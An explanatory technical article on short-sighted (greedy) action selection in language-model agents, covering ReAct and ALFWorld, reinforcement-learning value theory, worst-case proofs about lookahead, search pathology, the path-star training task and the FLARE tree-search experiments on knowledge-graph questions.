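# Short-sighted decisions in language-model planners, and whether lookahead or reflection corrects them

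## What it means for a language model to choose one step at a time

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), given the text so far. A program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Researchers also use these models as agents, which carry out tasks that take many actions, such as shopping on a website or tidying a simulated house. An agent takes an action, observes the result and then takes another. An action that looks good at one step can prevent a better outcome several steps later, and an agent that doesn't account for this is short-sighted, or myopic.

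### The agent loop

The standard loop comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). At each step the agent receives an observation, a text description of what it can now see. The model then writes either an action or a thought. An action goes to the environment, which returns a new observation. A thought doesn't change the environment and returns no observation. It is added to the context, the running transcript that the model reads before it writes anything else, and can affect later actions only in that way. Thoughts typically split a goal into subgoals, keep track of what is done, or guess where an object is likely to be.

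Yao and colleagues tried the loop on ALFWorld, a household game played in text, which many later experiments also use. Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues built it from an existing set of simulated rooms (*ALFWorld*, 2020). In three of its six types of task, the agent must clean, heat or cool an object before putting it away. In the other three, it must put an object somewhere, examine one under a lamp, or put away two of the same kind. *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) reproduces a game that opens with a list of the furniture in view and the instruction "put a pillow in armchair". The agent replies with commands such as "go to", "take", "open" or "heat". It sees only the place where it stands, so it often has to search drawers and cabinets, and when a command fails the game prints "Nothing happens". Some games contain more than 50 locations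 and take even an expert more than 50 steps.

Google's PaLM-540B model, given a few worked examples in the prompt and no further training, solved an average of 57% of 134 unseen games across six versions of the ReAct prompt, and 71% with the best version. With the best prompt that left out thoughts, it solved 45%. The thoughts may not explain the improvement, however. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the performance to how closely the worked examples resemble the task, and finds that neither interleaving thoughts with actions nor the specific content of the thoughts accounts for it.

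The loop does not require the model to compare where different actions would lead. A thought may contain a plan or just restate the goal. Either way, the agent commits to one action at a time, and it cannot undo some of those actions.

### Rewards and values

The vocabulary here comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn to collect reward. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto define the terms in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their textbook. A state is the current situation, including everything about the past that still matters for the future. An action moves the agent to a new state and yields a numerical reward. The return is the total reward, and the horizon is the number of steps over which a decision's consequences count. A policy is the rule for choosing an action in the current situation. For a ReAct agent, the model together with its prompt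 is the policy, and the transcript stands in for the state, which the agent cannot see in full.

*Introduction*, the textbook's opening chapter, distinguishes reward, which measures what is good immediately, from value, which measures what is good in the long run. A state may yield little reward each time and still have a high value, because states with higher rewards regularly follow it. The environment provides rewards, but an agent has to estimate values, which is much harder. The most important quantity for choosing an action is its action value, Q*, the total reward from taking that action now and acting optimally afterwards.

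In a game like ALFWorld, the agent receives a reward only at the end, so every option before the last move has an immediate reward of zero. The agent therefore has to rank its options by some other criterion, and whether its choices are short-sighted depends on that criterion.

### Two doors

Suppose an agent must open one of two doors, and the task ends after two steps.

| | Pay now | Pay at the next step | Total |
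|---|---|---|---|
| Door A | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Door B | 1 | 10 | 11 |

An agent that scores the doors by immediate reward compares 3 with 1, takes A and ends with 3. An agent that looks two steps ahead works out what follows each door, compares totals of 3 and 11, and takes B. A third agent has learned from experience to estimate total reward. It scores A at about 3 and B at about 11, so it takes B without simulating what follows.

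The first and last of these agents both use greedy selection, which means taking the action with the highest score at the current step. The first agent loses 8 points this way and the last loses none, so greedy selection does harm only when the score leaves out future rewards. The textbook proves more generally that an agent that always takes the action with the highest optimal action value, Q*, acts optimally over the whole task. The agent needs no separate knowledge of what comes next, because Q* already accounts for it.

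In the same chapter, the discount rate γ sets how short-sighted an agent is. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ. Door B is then worth 1 + 10γ and door A is worth 3, so B is the better choice whenever γ is above 0.2. At γ = 0 the agent considers only immediate reward, and the textbook calls it "myopic".

Both lookahead and a learned score can lead to the wrong choice. If the simulating agent mistakenly predicts that the room behind door B is empty, it compares 3 with 1 and takes A. The learned scorer fails if it puts B's total at 2. Its estimate can be far off and still lead to the correct choice, though, because any estimate above 3 ranks B first.

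When a language model writes "open drawer 2", it chooses those words using token probabilities, which reflect how text of this sort tends to continue. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat step-by-step reasoning as greedy selection on local scores of this kind, and prove that such selection can go arbitrarily wrong. In *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, Sharon (2026) calls token-by-token generation "inherently myopic".

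Calling step-by-step choice inherently short-sighted seems too strong. People who write down what they did usually had a goal, so a likely continuation may already serve a later goal, and training can add to this. *From r to Q* (2024) examines a small model after direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of whole answers, one preferred to the other. Comparing each token's probability before and after this training gives a score per token, and in an answer with planted errors, the tokens that carried the false statements stood out. The check was qualitative, and spotting an error already in the text is easier than foreseeing one. Still, training on preferences between whole answers had shaped the scores of single tokens. How far a given model's scores account for later steps has to be measured.

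### Where lookahead can sit

Lookahead means judging an action by working out what would follow from it before taking it. The example of the doors suggests that a designer can add lookahead in more than one place.

Lookahead can happen outside the model, in a program that calls the model many times. The program needs a world model, which is anything that predicts the result of an action, such as a simulator, a copy of the environment, or the language model itself when asked what would happen next. A rollout is one simulated sequence of future actions and outcomes, and a scorer rates the candidate actions or the rollouts. Tree search explores several branching futures and compares them, but it cannot explore them all. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, by Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, points out that K options at each of N steps make K to the power N sequences,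 so four options over ten steps make more than a million. Monte Carlo tree search therefore samples many rollouts, divides them between branches that look promising and branches it has hardly tried, and averages the results. Value backup then passes the value of later states back to the first action that leads to them. In the doors example, backup carries the 10 from the second step back to door B, which makes door B worth 11.

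A language model can also look ahead in its own text. A chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes out before its answer, and it may include lines such as "if I open B, then...". Reasoning models are language models trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write long chains of thought. With this kind of lookahead, no outside program guarantees that the model considers the alternatives or simulates them correctly.

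The remaining place is the scores. If training teaches the model to estimate action values, the lookahead has in effect happened beforehand.

*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) illustrates all three unusually cleanly because it builds them on one model. The model has a language-model architecture with 2.7 billion parameters and was trained only on text records of board games. For chess, it learned to list the legal moves with the chance of winning that Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, gave each one. It reached an Elo rating of 2923, which is grandmaster strength, by playing the move with the best score, without any search. This is greedy selection, and it works because Stockfish had already looked ahead when it produced the training labels. Search evidently still helped, since a Monte Carlo tree search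 with 2,000 simulations per move, in which the same model predicted and rated the positions, raised the estimate to 3209. The higher figure is approximate because the rating scale is anchored to blitz chess, for which the searching version would be too slow.

For the version that searches in its own text, Schultz and colleagues trained the model further to write out a small search tree in a single response. In one position, the model first scored a move to d6 highest. After following its top three moves one step further, it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move. Playing strength rose with the size of the tree. All this depended on an expert chess engine, Stockfish, to label millions of positions, and no comparable engine exists for booking travel or fixing software. Schultz and colleagues leave open how to design good value functions for general conversation.

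Replanning means carrying out only the first action of a plan and then planning again from the new state, so the agent need not follow later steps that were based on a bad forecast. Wang and colleagues build this into their planner. Reflection is the model's written criticism of its own plan or past attempt, which it uses to revise what it does next. Reflection need not involve lookahead, because a model can criticize a plan's wording or logic without working out where the plan leads.

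### Three things called greedy

The word "greedy" causes a good deal of confusion in this literature, since papers use it for three separate habits.

*Looking beyond the next token* (2025) gives the usual definition of greedy decoding, which is to take the single most probable token at each position, given everything before it. Text produced this way can show any amount of foresight. A model decoded greedily can write a ten-step plan and compare it with another, while a model whose tokens are sampled at random can still choose door A without looking ahead. Greedy decoding can, however, cause an agent to get stuck. Shridhar and colleagues saw that a fully deterministic agent tends to repeat a failed command, since the response "Nothing happens" does little to change what it writes next. They addressed this with beam search, which keeps several candidate wordings of the command, and tried them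 in turn. Yao and colleagues likewise suspected greedy decoding was the cause when their agent repeated the same thoughts and actions on a question-answering task.

Greedy selection, the habit in the two-door example, is a way of picking actions, and most of the work on planning concerns this kind of greediness. The two can overlap. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, compare their lookahead agents with a "reactive" one that executes "the greedy action" without listing candidates or scoring them separately.

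The last usage concerns exploration. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) uses "greediness" to mean that a model settles on the best action among the few it has tried and leaves the rest untested. The agents in the paper choose repeatedly among slot-machine-like options, or arms, whose payoffs they must discover. Pulling one arm does not change what the others pay, so the agent has no later consequences to foresee, as it would in the door problem. It lacks information that it can get only by trying the arms. A result about this habit is therefore weak evidence about the door problem, and vice versa.

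### Knowing the right answer

An experimenter can call a choice short-sighted only if they know which choice was better, and in most realistic tasks nobody knows. ALFWorld is an exception because its designers wrote the rules of every game in a formal language called PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language). A PDDL state is a list of facts. In an example from Shridhar and colleagues, the player is at the microwave, the mug is in the microwave, and the microwave is closed and can be opened. Each action is a rule that changes the list, so opening the microwave deletes "closed" and adds "open". A planning program can use these rules to search for the shortest sequence of actions from any state to the goal.

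Chen and Chen use this to compute action values exactly. For each candidate action, the planner Fast Downward finds the shortest plan from the resulting state, and Q* is the length of that plan plus one. Q* counts steps, so lower is better. If "open fridge 1" leaves four more steps and "go to shelf 2" leaves six, their values are 5 and 7, and going to the shelf has a regret of two steps.

However, the planner works from the full list of facts, including the contents of drawers the agent has never opened. An agent that looks for the mug in the wrong cabinet scores badly by this measure even if its search was sensible. A gap between its choice and the best one can therefore come from missing information as well as from not looking ahead.

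## What the theory says about greedy choice and lookahead

An exact Q* is available only in small or artificial tasks, so it matters how much an agent can lose by choosing with another score. Wang and colleagues analyze the worst case in four propositions with short proofs, and conclude that planning cannot be reduced to step-by-step reasoning. The proofs are correct apart from a small error in counting steps. But they concern scores that contain no information about the future, so the conclusion about language models does not follow. Older results from reinforcement learning and game search cover the more realistic case, in which the scores and the simulation are both partly right.

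### Four worst cases

For any score that rates action a above action b in some state, Wang and colleagues construct a world in which that preference is a mistake (Proposition 3.1). Neither action gives an immediate reward, and each leads to a room with a single exit. Taking the exit gives a reward of 0 after a and M after b, so the greedy agent ends with 0 while the best plan gets M. Because M can be arbitrarily large, the loss has no upper limit. The construction needs only two steps, and adding steps with no reward extends it to any longer horizon.

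Beam search keeps the B partial plans with the highest total scores and discards the rest. Proposition 3.2 shows that it can still discard the good action, using an example with one good action, scored 0, and B + 1 decoys, each scored 1. With a width of three, the beam keeps three of the four decoys and drops the good action before the search reaches its reward. Three decoys would be enough, since they already fill the beam. A wide enough beam would keep the good action in this example, but the proof can add more decoys for any width. Real tasks have a limited number of actions, so a beam with room for every first action cannot lose the best one at the first step. It can still lose it later, because the number of partial plans multiplies with each step.

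In Proposition 3.3, the agent is back in the two rooms, now with one step of lookahead. It simulates what follows each action and adds up the rewards, which total 0 for a and M for b, so it takes b. The same calculation identifies the good action among the decoys, so one step of lookahead solves both worlds.

Deeper lookahead also has a worst case. Proposition B.1, in the paper's appendix, describes an agent that adds up the next k rewards, ignores all later ones, and breaks ties with the misleading score. The agent faces a series of identical choices, each of which begins a stretch of k + 1 steps. The first k steps give no reward whichever action the agent took. The last step gives Rmax, the largest reward in the environment, if the agent chose well, and nothing if it chose badly. Because that reward comes one step after the agent stops counting, the actions always tie, and the misleading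 score leads the agent to lose Rmax on every choice.

A task of H steps has room for (H − 1)/(k + 1) such choices, rounded down. With H = 13, the agent loses 6 Rmax at k = 1 and 3 Rmax at k = 3. Replanning after every step doesn't prevent these losses, because by the time the agent can see the reward, it is in a corridor with no choices left.

### A slip in the counting

The two results on lookahead count steps differently. With k = 1, the proof of Proposition 3.3 adds two rewards, one for the action and one for the exit from the room, while Appendix B adds only one. Under Appendix B's definition, the agent in the two rooms compares 0 with 0, breaks the tie with the misleading score and takes a, so Proposition 3.3 fails on its own example. Appendix B's k = 1 is the same rule that the paper elsewhere calls greedy, choosing by immediate reward.

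Proposition 3.3 is true if one step of lookahead is defined as simulating the action and one step beyond it. If B.1 uses the same definition, each stretch has to be one step longer, and the losses for H = 13 fall to 4 Rmax and 2 Rmax.

B.1 is also only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, although Wang and colleagues present it as the worst-case loss itself. A single irreversible choice can lose more reward than a series of small ones. Suppose the good branch gives no reward for k steps and Rmax at every step after that, while the bad branch never gives any. An agent that chooses the bad branch on its first move loses (H − k) Rmax.

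| Losses for H = 13, in units of Rmax | k = 1 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| B.1 as published (k rewards counted) | 6 | 3 |
| B.1 with the count used in Proposition 3.3 (k + 1 rewards) | 4 | 2 |
| One irreversible choice (k rewards counted) | 12 | 10 |

Going from depth 1 to depth 3 halves the loss in the first two rows and barely changes it in the last. The benefit of a little extra lookahead therefore depends on where the rewards are in a task and whether the agent can turn back. Jiang, Singh and Tewari study this for agents with an accurate model of the world in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*. They identify properties of the rewards and of how actions change the state that keep the loss from shallow planning small.

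### What the proofs assume about scores

Wang and colleagues designed the rewards in all four constructions to contradict the score. They state that they do not assume the score estimates Q*. If it did, the greedy agent in the two rooms would take b.

Greedy selection on Q* is optimal, and the proof is short. An action's Q* is its immediate reward plus the best total obtainable from the next state, so the highest Q* in a state equals the best total obtainable from that state. An agent that takes the action with the highest Q* collects the immediate reward and reaches a state from which it can still obtain the rest. If it does this at every step, it collects the whole total. Proposition 3.3 nonetheless states that any policy based only on step-by-step scores earns nothing in its world, but this holds only for scores that rate a above b.

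The proof of Proposition 3.1 fixes the score first, then constructs a world where choosing by that score fails. But a language model's scores depend on the task description it reads. If the description mentions a prize behind b, the model may well rate b higher. The proof therefore applies to a language model only where nothing the model has read or learned points to the prize.

Proposition 3.3 also gives the lookahead agent the true rewards, while the greedy agent has only the misleading score. If the lookahead agent simulated the same steps but rated them with that score, and the score rated the two exits equally, a would still have the higher total and lookahead would not change the choice. Some of lookahead's advantage in the proposition therefore comes from access to the true rewards, which an agent booking a flight or repairing a program usually lacks.

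How often a language model's scores actually mislead it is a separate question, which Wang and colleagues' experiments address.

### When the score is roughly right

Most scores are neither useless nor exact. Suppose an agent estimates the value of every state with an error of at most e. It simulates h steps with an exact model of the world, adds up the rewards, and uses its estimate for everything that follows. Because the estimate applies only after h steps, discounting reduces its error to at most γʰe, where γ is the discount factor. The agent may underestimate the best action by that amount and overestimate another by the same amount, so its choice falls short of the best one by at most 2γʰe.

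This happens at every step, so the losses add up. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, prove that if each choice falls short by at most D, the total loss is at most D + γD + γ²D and so on, which comes to D/(1 − γ). An agent that looks h steps ahead and replans after each action therefore loses at most

2γʰe / (1 − γ).

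With γ = 0.95 and e = 1, the limit is 38 at h = 1, about 31 at h = 5 and about 14 at h = 20. Greedy selection on estimates of Q* with the same error corresponds to h = 0 and has a limit of 40. With γ = 0.8, which discounts the future more heavily, the limit falls much faster, from 8 at h = 1 to 3.3 at h = 5.

These figures are weak guarantees. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no agent can lose more than 20 in total at γ = 0.95, so a guarantee of losing at most 38 adds no information. The formula gives a bound below 20 only from h = 14 onward. The actual loss may be far smaller than the bound, because an error in a score does harm only when it changes which action ranks first.

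The formula also explains the failure in Proposition B.1. The agent there counts all rewards after its last simulated step as zero, so its e is as large as the rewards it leaves out. Adding a rough estimate of those rewards at the end of each rollout can help more than simulating several extra steps.

*Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (2019) gives a comparable limit for tasks with a fixed number of steps, H. An agent computes values backward from the end of the task in jumps of h steps, and each computation adds an error of at most e. The resulting policy loses at most 2He/h. With H = 12, that is 24e for one-step jumps and 8e for three-step jumps, because longer jumps require fewer computations that can add error. Each jump is exact only if the agent can search h steps ahead perfectly.

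### Errors in the simulation

An exact model of the world is a strong assumption, especially if the simulator is itself a language model. Suppose the simulator predicts each step correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent. The chance of a rollout with no errors is then 0.9⁵, or 59%, for five steps and 35% for ten. To get 90% of ten-step rollouts entirely right, the simulator would need to be about 99% accurate at each step.

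This arithmetic can overstate or understate the effect of simulator errors. A rollout that gets a detail wrong, such as the color of a mug, may still rank the actions correctly. But after a mistake, the simulator continues from a state that doesn't exist, so its later predictions may be less accurate than usual. Averaging over many rollouts reduces random errors but not errors the simulator makes every time. How accurate language models are as simulators has to be measured.

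Lookahead thus reduces the effect of errors in the agent's values but adds errors in predicting the next state. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) bounds a lookahead agent's loss in terms of these two errors and any failure to find the best plan among those it could simulate. The paper uses this bound to show that lookahead withstands certain errors better than one-step greedy choice. The benefit depends on whether the value error or the prediction error is larger.

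*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes the discount factor that defines the task from the one the agent uses for planning. The agent estimates a model of the world from a limited number of observations and finds the best policy for that model. Planning with a discount factor lower than the task's makes the agent more short-sighted. This often helps when the model is estimated, though with an exact model it can only hurt or make no difference.

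Their explanation is overfitting, the tendency of a flexible method to fit noise in a small sample. At a planning discount of 0, only immediate rewards matter, so if the agent knows the rewards and there are no ties, only one policy can be optimal, whatever the agent believes about the consequences of its actions. As the discount rises, more policies can be optimal, depending on those beliefs. With 10 states and 2 actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies can be optimal at a high enough discount. The more policies can be optimal, the more likely it is that one of them looks best only because of errors in the estimated model.

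Jiang and colleagues prove a two-part upper bound on the resulting loss. The first part comes from ignoring distant rewards and shrinks as the planning discount factor rises. The second comes from errors in the model, and it grows with the discount factor but shrinks with more data. The bound is too loose to use for choosing a horizon. With 10 states, 2 actions and ten observations of each action in each state, the bound at 95% confidence exceeds the largest possible loss at every discount factor.

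The experiments are more convincing. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems of that size with a true discount of 0.99, and gave the agent between 5 and 50 short records of random behavior to learn from. The best planning discount was on average below 0.65. By a common rule of thumb, which takes 1/(1 − γ) as the horizon, that means planning about three steps ahead when the true horizon is about 100. The best discount rose as the agent received more data, and a standard method of testing candidates on held-out data came close to it for each amount of data.

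The same pattern appeared with an exact simulator when the agent had too little time to use it fully. Jiang and colleagues ran Monte Carlo tree search on RockSample, a benchmark with partly hidden states, using 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 rollouts per decision. An intermediate search depth worked best in all three cases, and the best depth increased with the number of rollouts. With few rollouts, a deep search samples each branch too rarely to estimate its value reliably.

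A language model's mistakes about the world differ from the sampling errors in these experiments, since a model can be confidently wrong in the same way every time. But it is probably still true that the right search depth depends on how good the simulator is, and that searching deeper with a poor one can make decisions worse. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) sets the depth separately for each state. Its agent learns how much error its model accumulates around a state and plans only as far ahead as that error allows. In the paper's experiments, this made learning significantly more efficient than with the comparison methods.

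### The cost of looking further

Lookahead can require many simulations even when the simulator is perfect. Kearns and colleagues studied planners that can ask a simulator for a random outcome of any action in any state. Their algorithm tries each of k actions C times, repeats this from every resulting state to depth H, and then works backward to estimate the value of each first action. Surprisingly, the number of simulated outcomes doesn't depend on how many states the world has, but it does grow as (kC) to the power H. With four actions, three samples of each and a depth of five, the algorithm needs about 250,000 simulated outcomes. If every action has only one possible result, a single sample is enough, and the number drops to about 1,000.

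Kearns and colleagues also prove that no planner can avoid exponential growth if it has only a simulator. The proof uses a tree with two branches at every step and a single reward at the end of one randomly chosen path. Nothing along the way indicates where the reward is, so the planner has to search the tree more or less blindly. With a discount factor of 0.95, guaranteeing a result within a tenth of the largest reward requires a tree about 45 steps deep, which has some 35 trillion paths.

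Practical planners avoid this by using information the simulator doesn't provide. Kearns and colleagues suggest pruning the tree and putting value estimates at the ends of its branches, where their basic algorithm puts zeros. A language model can do both by proposing a few sensible actions and rating the states they lead to. The search then depends on the model's judgment at every level, and a bad proposal can exclude the best action as completely as the decoys did in Proposition 3.2.

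### Games in which deeper search chooses worse

In some games a deeper search leads to worse choices even though the program simulates every move perfectly. *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (Nau, 1982) showed this in a game invented by Judea Pearl. Each square of a board contains a 0 or a 1, placed at random. One player cuts the board in half vertically and discards a half, the other does the same horizontally, and they alternate until one square is left. If that square contains a 1, the player who moved last wins.

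The program looks a set number of moves ahead and scores the boards it reaches by counting the 1s. It then works backward, assuming that each player will choose the best move for their own side. Nau calculated how often it picks the winning move when one of two moves wins and the other loses. Fifteen moves from the end, a search one move deep chose correctly 58.8% of the time. As the search deepened, the rate fell unevenly to 50.1% at a depth of thirteen, no better than chance. Only a search deep enough to determine the outcome was always right.

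The score becomes much more accurate toward the end of Pearl's game, so worsening scores deeper in the game are not the cause. Nau looked instead at how the values of neighboring positions are related. In Pearl's game, the values of two positions that a player can move to are independent. Nau designed a second game with the same moves and the same score, in which each move changes a position's strength only slightly, so neighboring positions tend to have similar values. In simulations of this game starting fourteen moves from the end, the share of correct choices rose from 87.7% at a search depth of one to 98.1% at a depth of twelve. Nau suggests that chess and checkers behave like the second game, which would explain why deeper search has helped chess programs so much.

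*Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2024) proves that Monte Carlo tree search, too, can choose worse moves with more search, even if it scores every position perfectly. The theorem covers games in which every wrong move by the player who is ahead hands the win to the opponent. It also requires the search to explore so heavily that it spreads its effort almost evenly over the tree, so that averaging makes good and bad moves look alike. This second condition is extreme. In games with outcomes of +1 and −1, a search of 1,000 positions meets it only if the setting that controls exploration exceeds about 8,500. The paper's experiments also found the effect in a range of games from the same family.

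Looking further ahead can lead to worse choices even when an agent has no opponent, as in household tasks. In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) found positions where deeper search made worse choices in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and the 8-puzzle, a single-player sliding-tile puzzle. *Lookahead Pathology in Real Time Path Finding* (2006) studies the effect in an agent that starts moving before it has finished searching for a route.

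According to Nguyen and Ramanujan's summary of earlier work, the effect is strongest when there are many moves to choose from, when neighboring positions differ greatly in value, and when the score has few distinct levels. Large differences in value are probably a small risk in a text game like ALFWorld, where a wrong move often wastes only a few steps. Having few score levels is more worrying for language-model agents, because a model that rates each plan as simply good or bad uses about as coarse a score as possible.

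### When training does not teach the first step

All these results take the agent's scores as given. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) ask whether training a model to predict the next token can produce good scores. They distinguish this from the more familiar problem of small errors accumulating as a model writes. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer has only about a 13% chance of being free of errors. Such errors can stop a model from carrying out a plan even if it has learned a good one. Bachmann and Nagarajan describe a task in which the model never learns to plan.

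The task is to find a path in a star-shaped graph. Several separate paths lead outward from a central node, and the goal is the last node of one of them. The model reads a shuffled list of the connections, along with the start and the goal, and has to write out the path between them. This is easy to do backward from the goal, because only one connection leads into each node along the way. If the model works forward, only the first step is hard, because it has to know which path ends at the goal before it writes the first node after the start. From there, it only has to follow the connections.

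Standard training, known as teacher forcing, gives the model the correct answer up to each token and trains it to predict the next one. From the second step on, the model can do this by looking up the connection that leads out of the node it was just given. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's body language. Once the model has learned the cheat, it learns nothing more from the later nodes. Only the first node still requires planning, and a single token provides little training signal. To predict it, the model must combine several operations correctly, and it gets no credit for getting all but one right. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that, under certain assumptions, the time needed to learn such a combination grows exponentially with its length.

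They tested this on small Transformers trained from scratch, on the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and on Mamba, a different type of network. Even after fitting 200,000 training examples perfectly, the models found the right path in new graphs of the same shape only about as often as random guessing would, or one time in five when there were five paths. The models had learned only the cheat. When the researchers supplied a randomly chosen first node, the models followed its path outward almost without error, whether or not it led to the goal.

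Two changes to the training support this diagnosis. Models trained to write the path backward, from goal to start, did far better, and even those trained from scratch could solve the task. The other change, called teacherless training, replaced the revealed part of the answer with meaningless tokens, which made the cheat impossible. This worked on some of the easier graphs, but on most of the others the models could not even fit the training examples.

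Bachmann and Nagarajan's own test suggests that external lookahead would solve this task, although they argue that no program wrapped around such a model could recover a plan from it. A program could try each possible first node, let the model continue from there, and keep the path that ends at the goal. This would work because the model predicts what follows the first node almost perfectly, even though its preference among first nodes is worthless. The rollouts would have to run to the end of each path, since a shorter one would not show where the path leads. Proposition B.1 describes this situation, in which rewards just beyond the last simulated step make lookahead useless.

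Several later papers studied the example. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) re-examines the explanation and notes that the teacherless method did not work consistently. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) reports that models solve the task reliably if they learn to predict missing tokens from many parts of the sequence, including later ones. *Looking beyond the next token* keeps teacher forcing but copies part of the later path into the training text as a hint about where the path is going. Models trained this way solved longer versions of the problem. This last result is hard to reconcile with a blanket claim that next-token training cannot teach planning. The order of information in the training text seems to matter at least as much as the training objective.

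The failure also depends on the model having to give its first node immediately. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that finding this node requires tracing the path back from the goal, and the training text doesn't include those steps before the answer. If the model writes out the backward path first, each step is easy to predict, as the reversed training showed.

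## Experiments that change only how the next action is chosen

Wang and colleagues tested how often a language model's scores mislead it, and whether lookahead helps when they do, by giving the same models the same questions and changing the rule for choosing the next action. With rules that considered more steps ahead, the models took fewer bad first steps and found more correct answers. But the most successful rule also used a different method to rate options, so the experiments can't show how much of its advantage came from looking ahead.

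### Walking a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as labeled links between entities, such as a link from a film to its director and another from the director to a city of birth. To answer a question, an agent starts at an entity named in the question and follows one link, or hop, at a time toward the answer.

Suppose an agent starts at a film's entry and must find the currency of the country where the film's director was born. The right first move is to follow the link to the director. A link labeled "country" looks more relevant to the question, but it leads to the country where the film was produced.

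Wang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 (with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters), GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on three sets of questions about Freebase, a large public knowledge graph. WebQSP questions need one or two hops, ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ) questions typically need two to four, and GrailQA questions combine facts in more complex ways. Each model ran in two existing frameworks, Think-on-Graph and Plan-on-Graph, which prompt the model and manage the walk through the graph. Plan-on-Graph also splits the question into parts and can correct its path.

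For every question, the researchers cut out a piece of the graph that contained at least one path to the answer. The agent could see every available link and where it led, so missing data could not explain a failure.

Wang and colleagues compared four rules for choosing the next link. The single-step rule scores each link by itself and takes the best one. Beam search keeps eight partial paths at a time. The lookahead rule follows each link for two steps, choosing the second greedily, and adds the two scores. The last rule is FLARE (Future-aware Lookahead with Reward Estimation), a tree search they designed.

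### Myopic traps

To study bad first steps directly, Wang and colleagues looked for what they call myopic traps, which are first steps that rank near the top on the single-step rule's score but leave the agent much worse off than some alternative. To find them, they rated every possible first step for a question using both that score and the graph itself. The graph rating took into account whether the answer was still reachable after the step and how long the shortest remaining path was. In the film example, the "country" link would be a trap. Every question also had to offer at least one first step that was not a trap and still led to the answer.

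| | Single step | Beam search | Lookahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trap chosen at first step | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| Correct answer after a first error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |
| Average step of first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

An error here is an action that leaves every optimal path. Beam search chose traps more often than the single-step rule did, even though it considered more paths. Wang and colleagues attribute this to beam search adding up the same local scores, which favors paths that look relevant from the start. Two-step lookahead chose traps less than half as often as the single-step rule.

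The single-step rule's high rate is partly due to the test's design. A trap has to score well on the rating that this rule maximizes, so the rule was bound to choose many traps. The difference between rules is therefore more informative than the 55.6% itself.

These rates also cannot apply to all the questions. On WebQSP, the single-step rule chose a trap 51.8% of the time and reached the right answer after only 6.1% of first errors. If those rates held for every question, its accuracy could not exceed about 51%, but it averaged 78.2%. Most likely, the rates cover only questions for which the researchers could build a trap. The models may also have answered some questions from memory after taking a wrong turn. Either way, the table shows how the rules behave when a trap is present, but not how common traps are.

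In another test, Wang and colleagues forced the agent's first action to be either a trap or a sound step, then compared what followed. They conclude that early mistakes grow over the following steps and are hard to reverse. Every question had a sound first step available, so impossible questions can't explain the failures. But success is almost certain to fall after a forced trap, because a trap is by definition a step with worse prospects. Some traps make the answer unreachable whatever the agent does next, so low recovery reflects the graph as well as the agent.

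### How FLARE chooses an action

At each entity, the language model proposes up to eight links. FLARE then runs 16 simulations, each up to three steps long. The results of the simulated steps come from the graph itself, so following a link in simulation leads to the same entity as actually following it.

A formula divides the simulations among the links. FLARE follows the link with the highest value of

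Q + 1.4 √(log N / (n + 1)),

where Q is the average score of the simulated paths that used this link, N is the number of visits to the current entity, and n is the number of times the search has tried this link. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the search has visited the film 10 times. A link with an average of 0.8 after five tries gets about 1.67, and a link with an average of 0.6 after one try gets about 2.10. The next simulation follows the second link, because the search knows less about it.

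The language model then compares several complete simulated paths and gives each a relative score, whereas the other three rules add up scores for separate steps. To save work, FLARE stores up to 200 scored paths and reuses a score when a new path is at least 0.9 similar to an old one.

In the next step, value backup, FLARE credits each path's score to every link along it and averages the scores for each link. If paths through the director tend to reach a plausible currency, the link to the director gains value, even though it looked unpromising by itself. After the last simulation, the agent follows whichever first link has the highest average, then replans from the new entity.

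It is unclear how far FLARE looks ahead. The paper's text describes rollouts with a fixed depth of three, but the published pseudocode ends a simulation as soon as it reaches an entity that the search has not expanded before. Under the pseudocode, the first simulation only lists the available links. If the search then tries all eight links once, seven simulations remain that could go beyond the first step.

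### Accuracy and cost

FLARE had the highest accuracy in all 24 combinations of model, framework and question set. The table shows averages over the four models and two frameworks.

| Correct top answers (%) | CWQ | WebQSP | GrailQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 59.8 | 78.2 | 76.5 |
| Beam search | 63.3 | 81.8 | 79.0 |
| Lookahead | 66.5 | 84.7 | 81.6 |
| FLARE | 71.8 | 89.9 | 87.8 |

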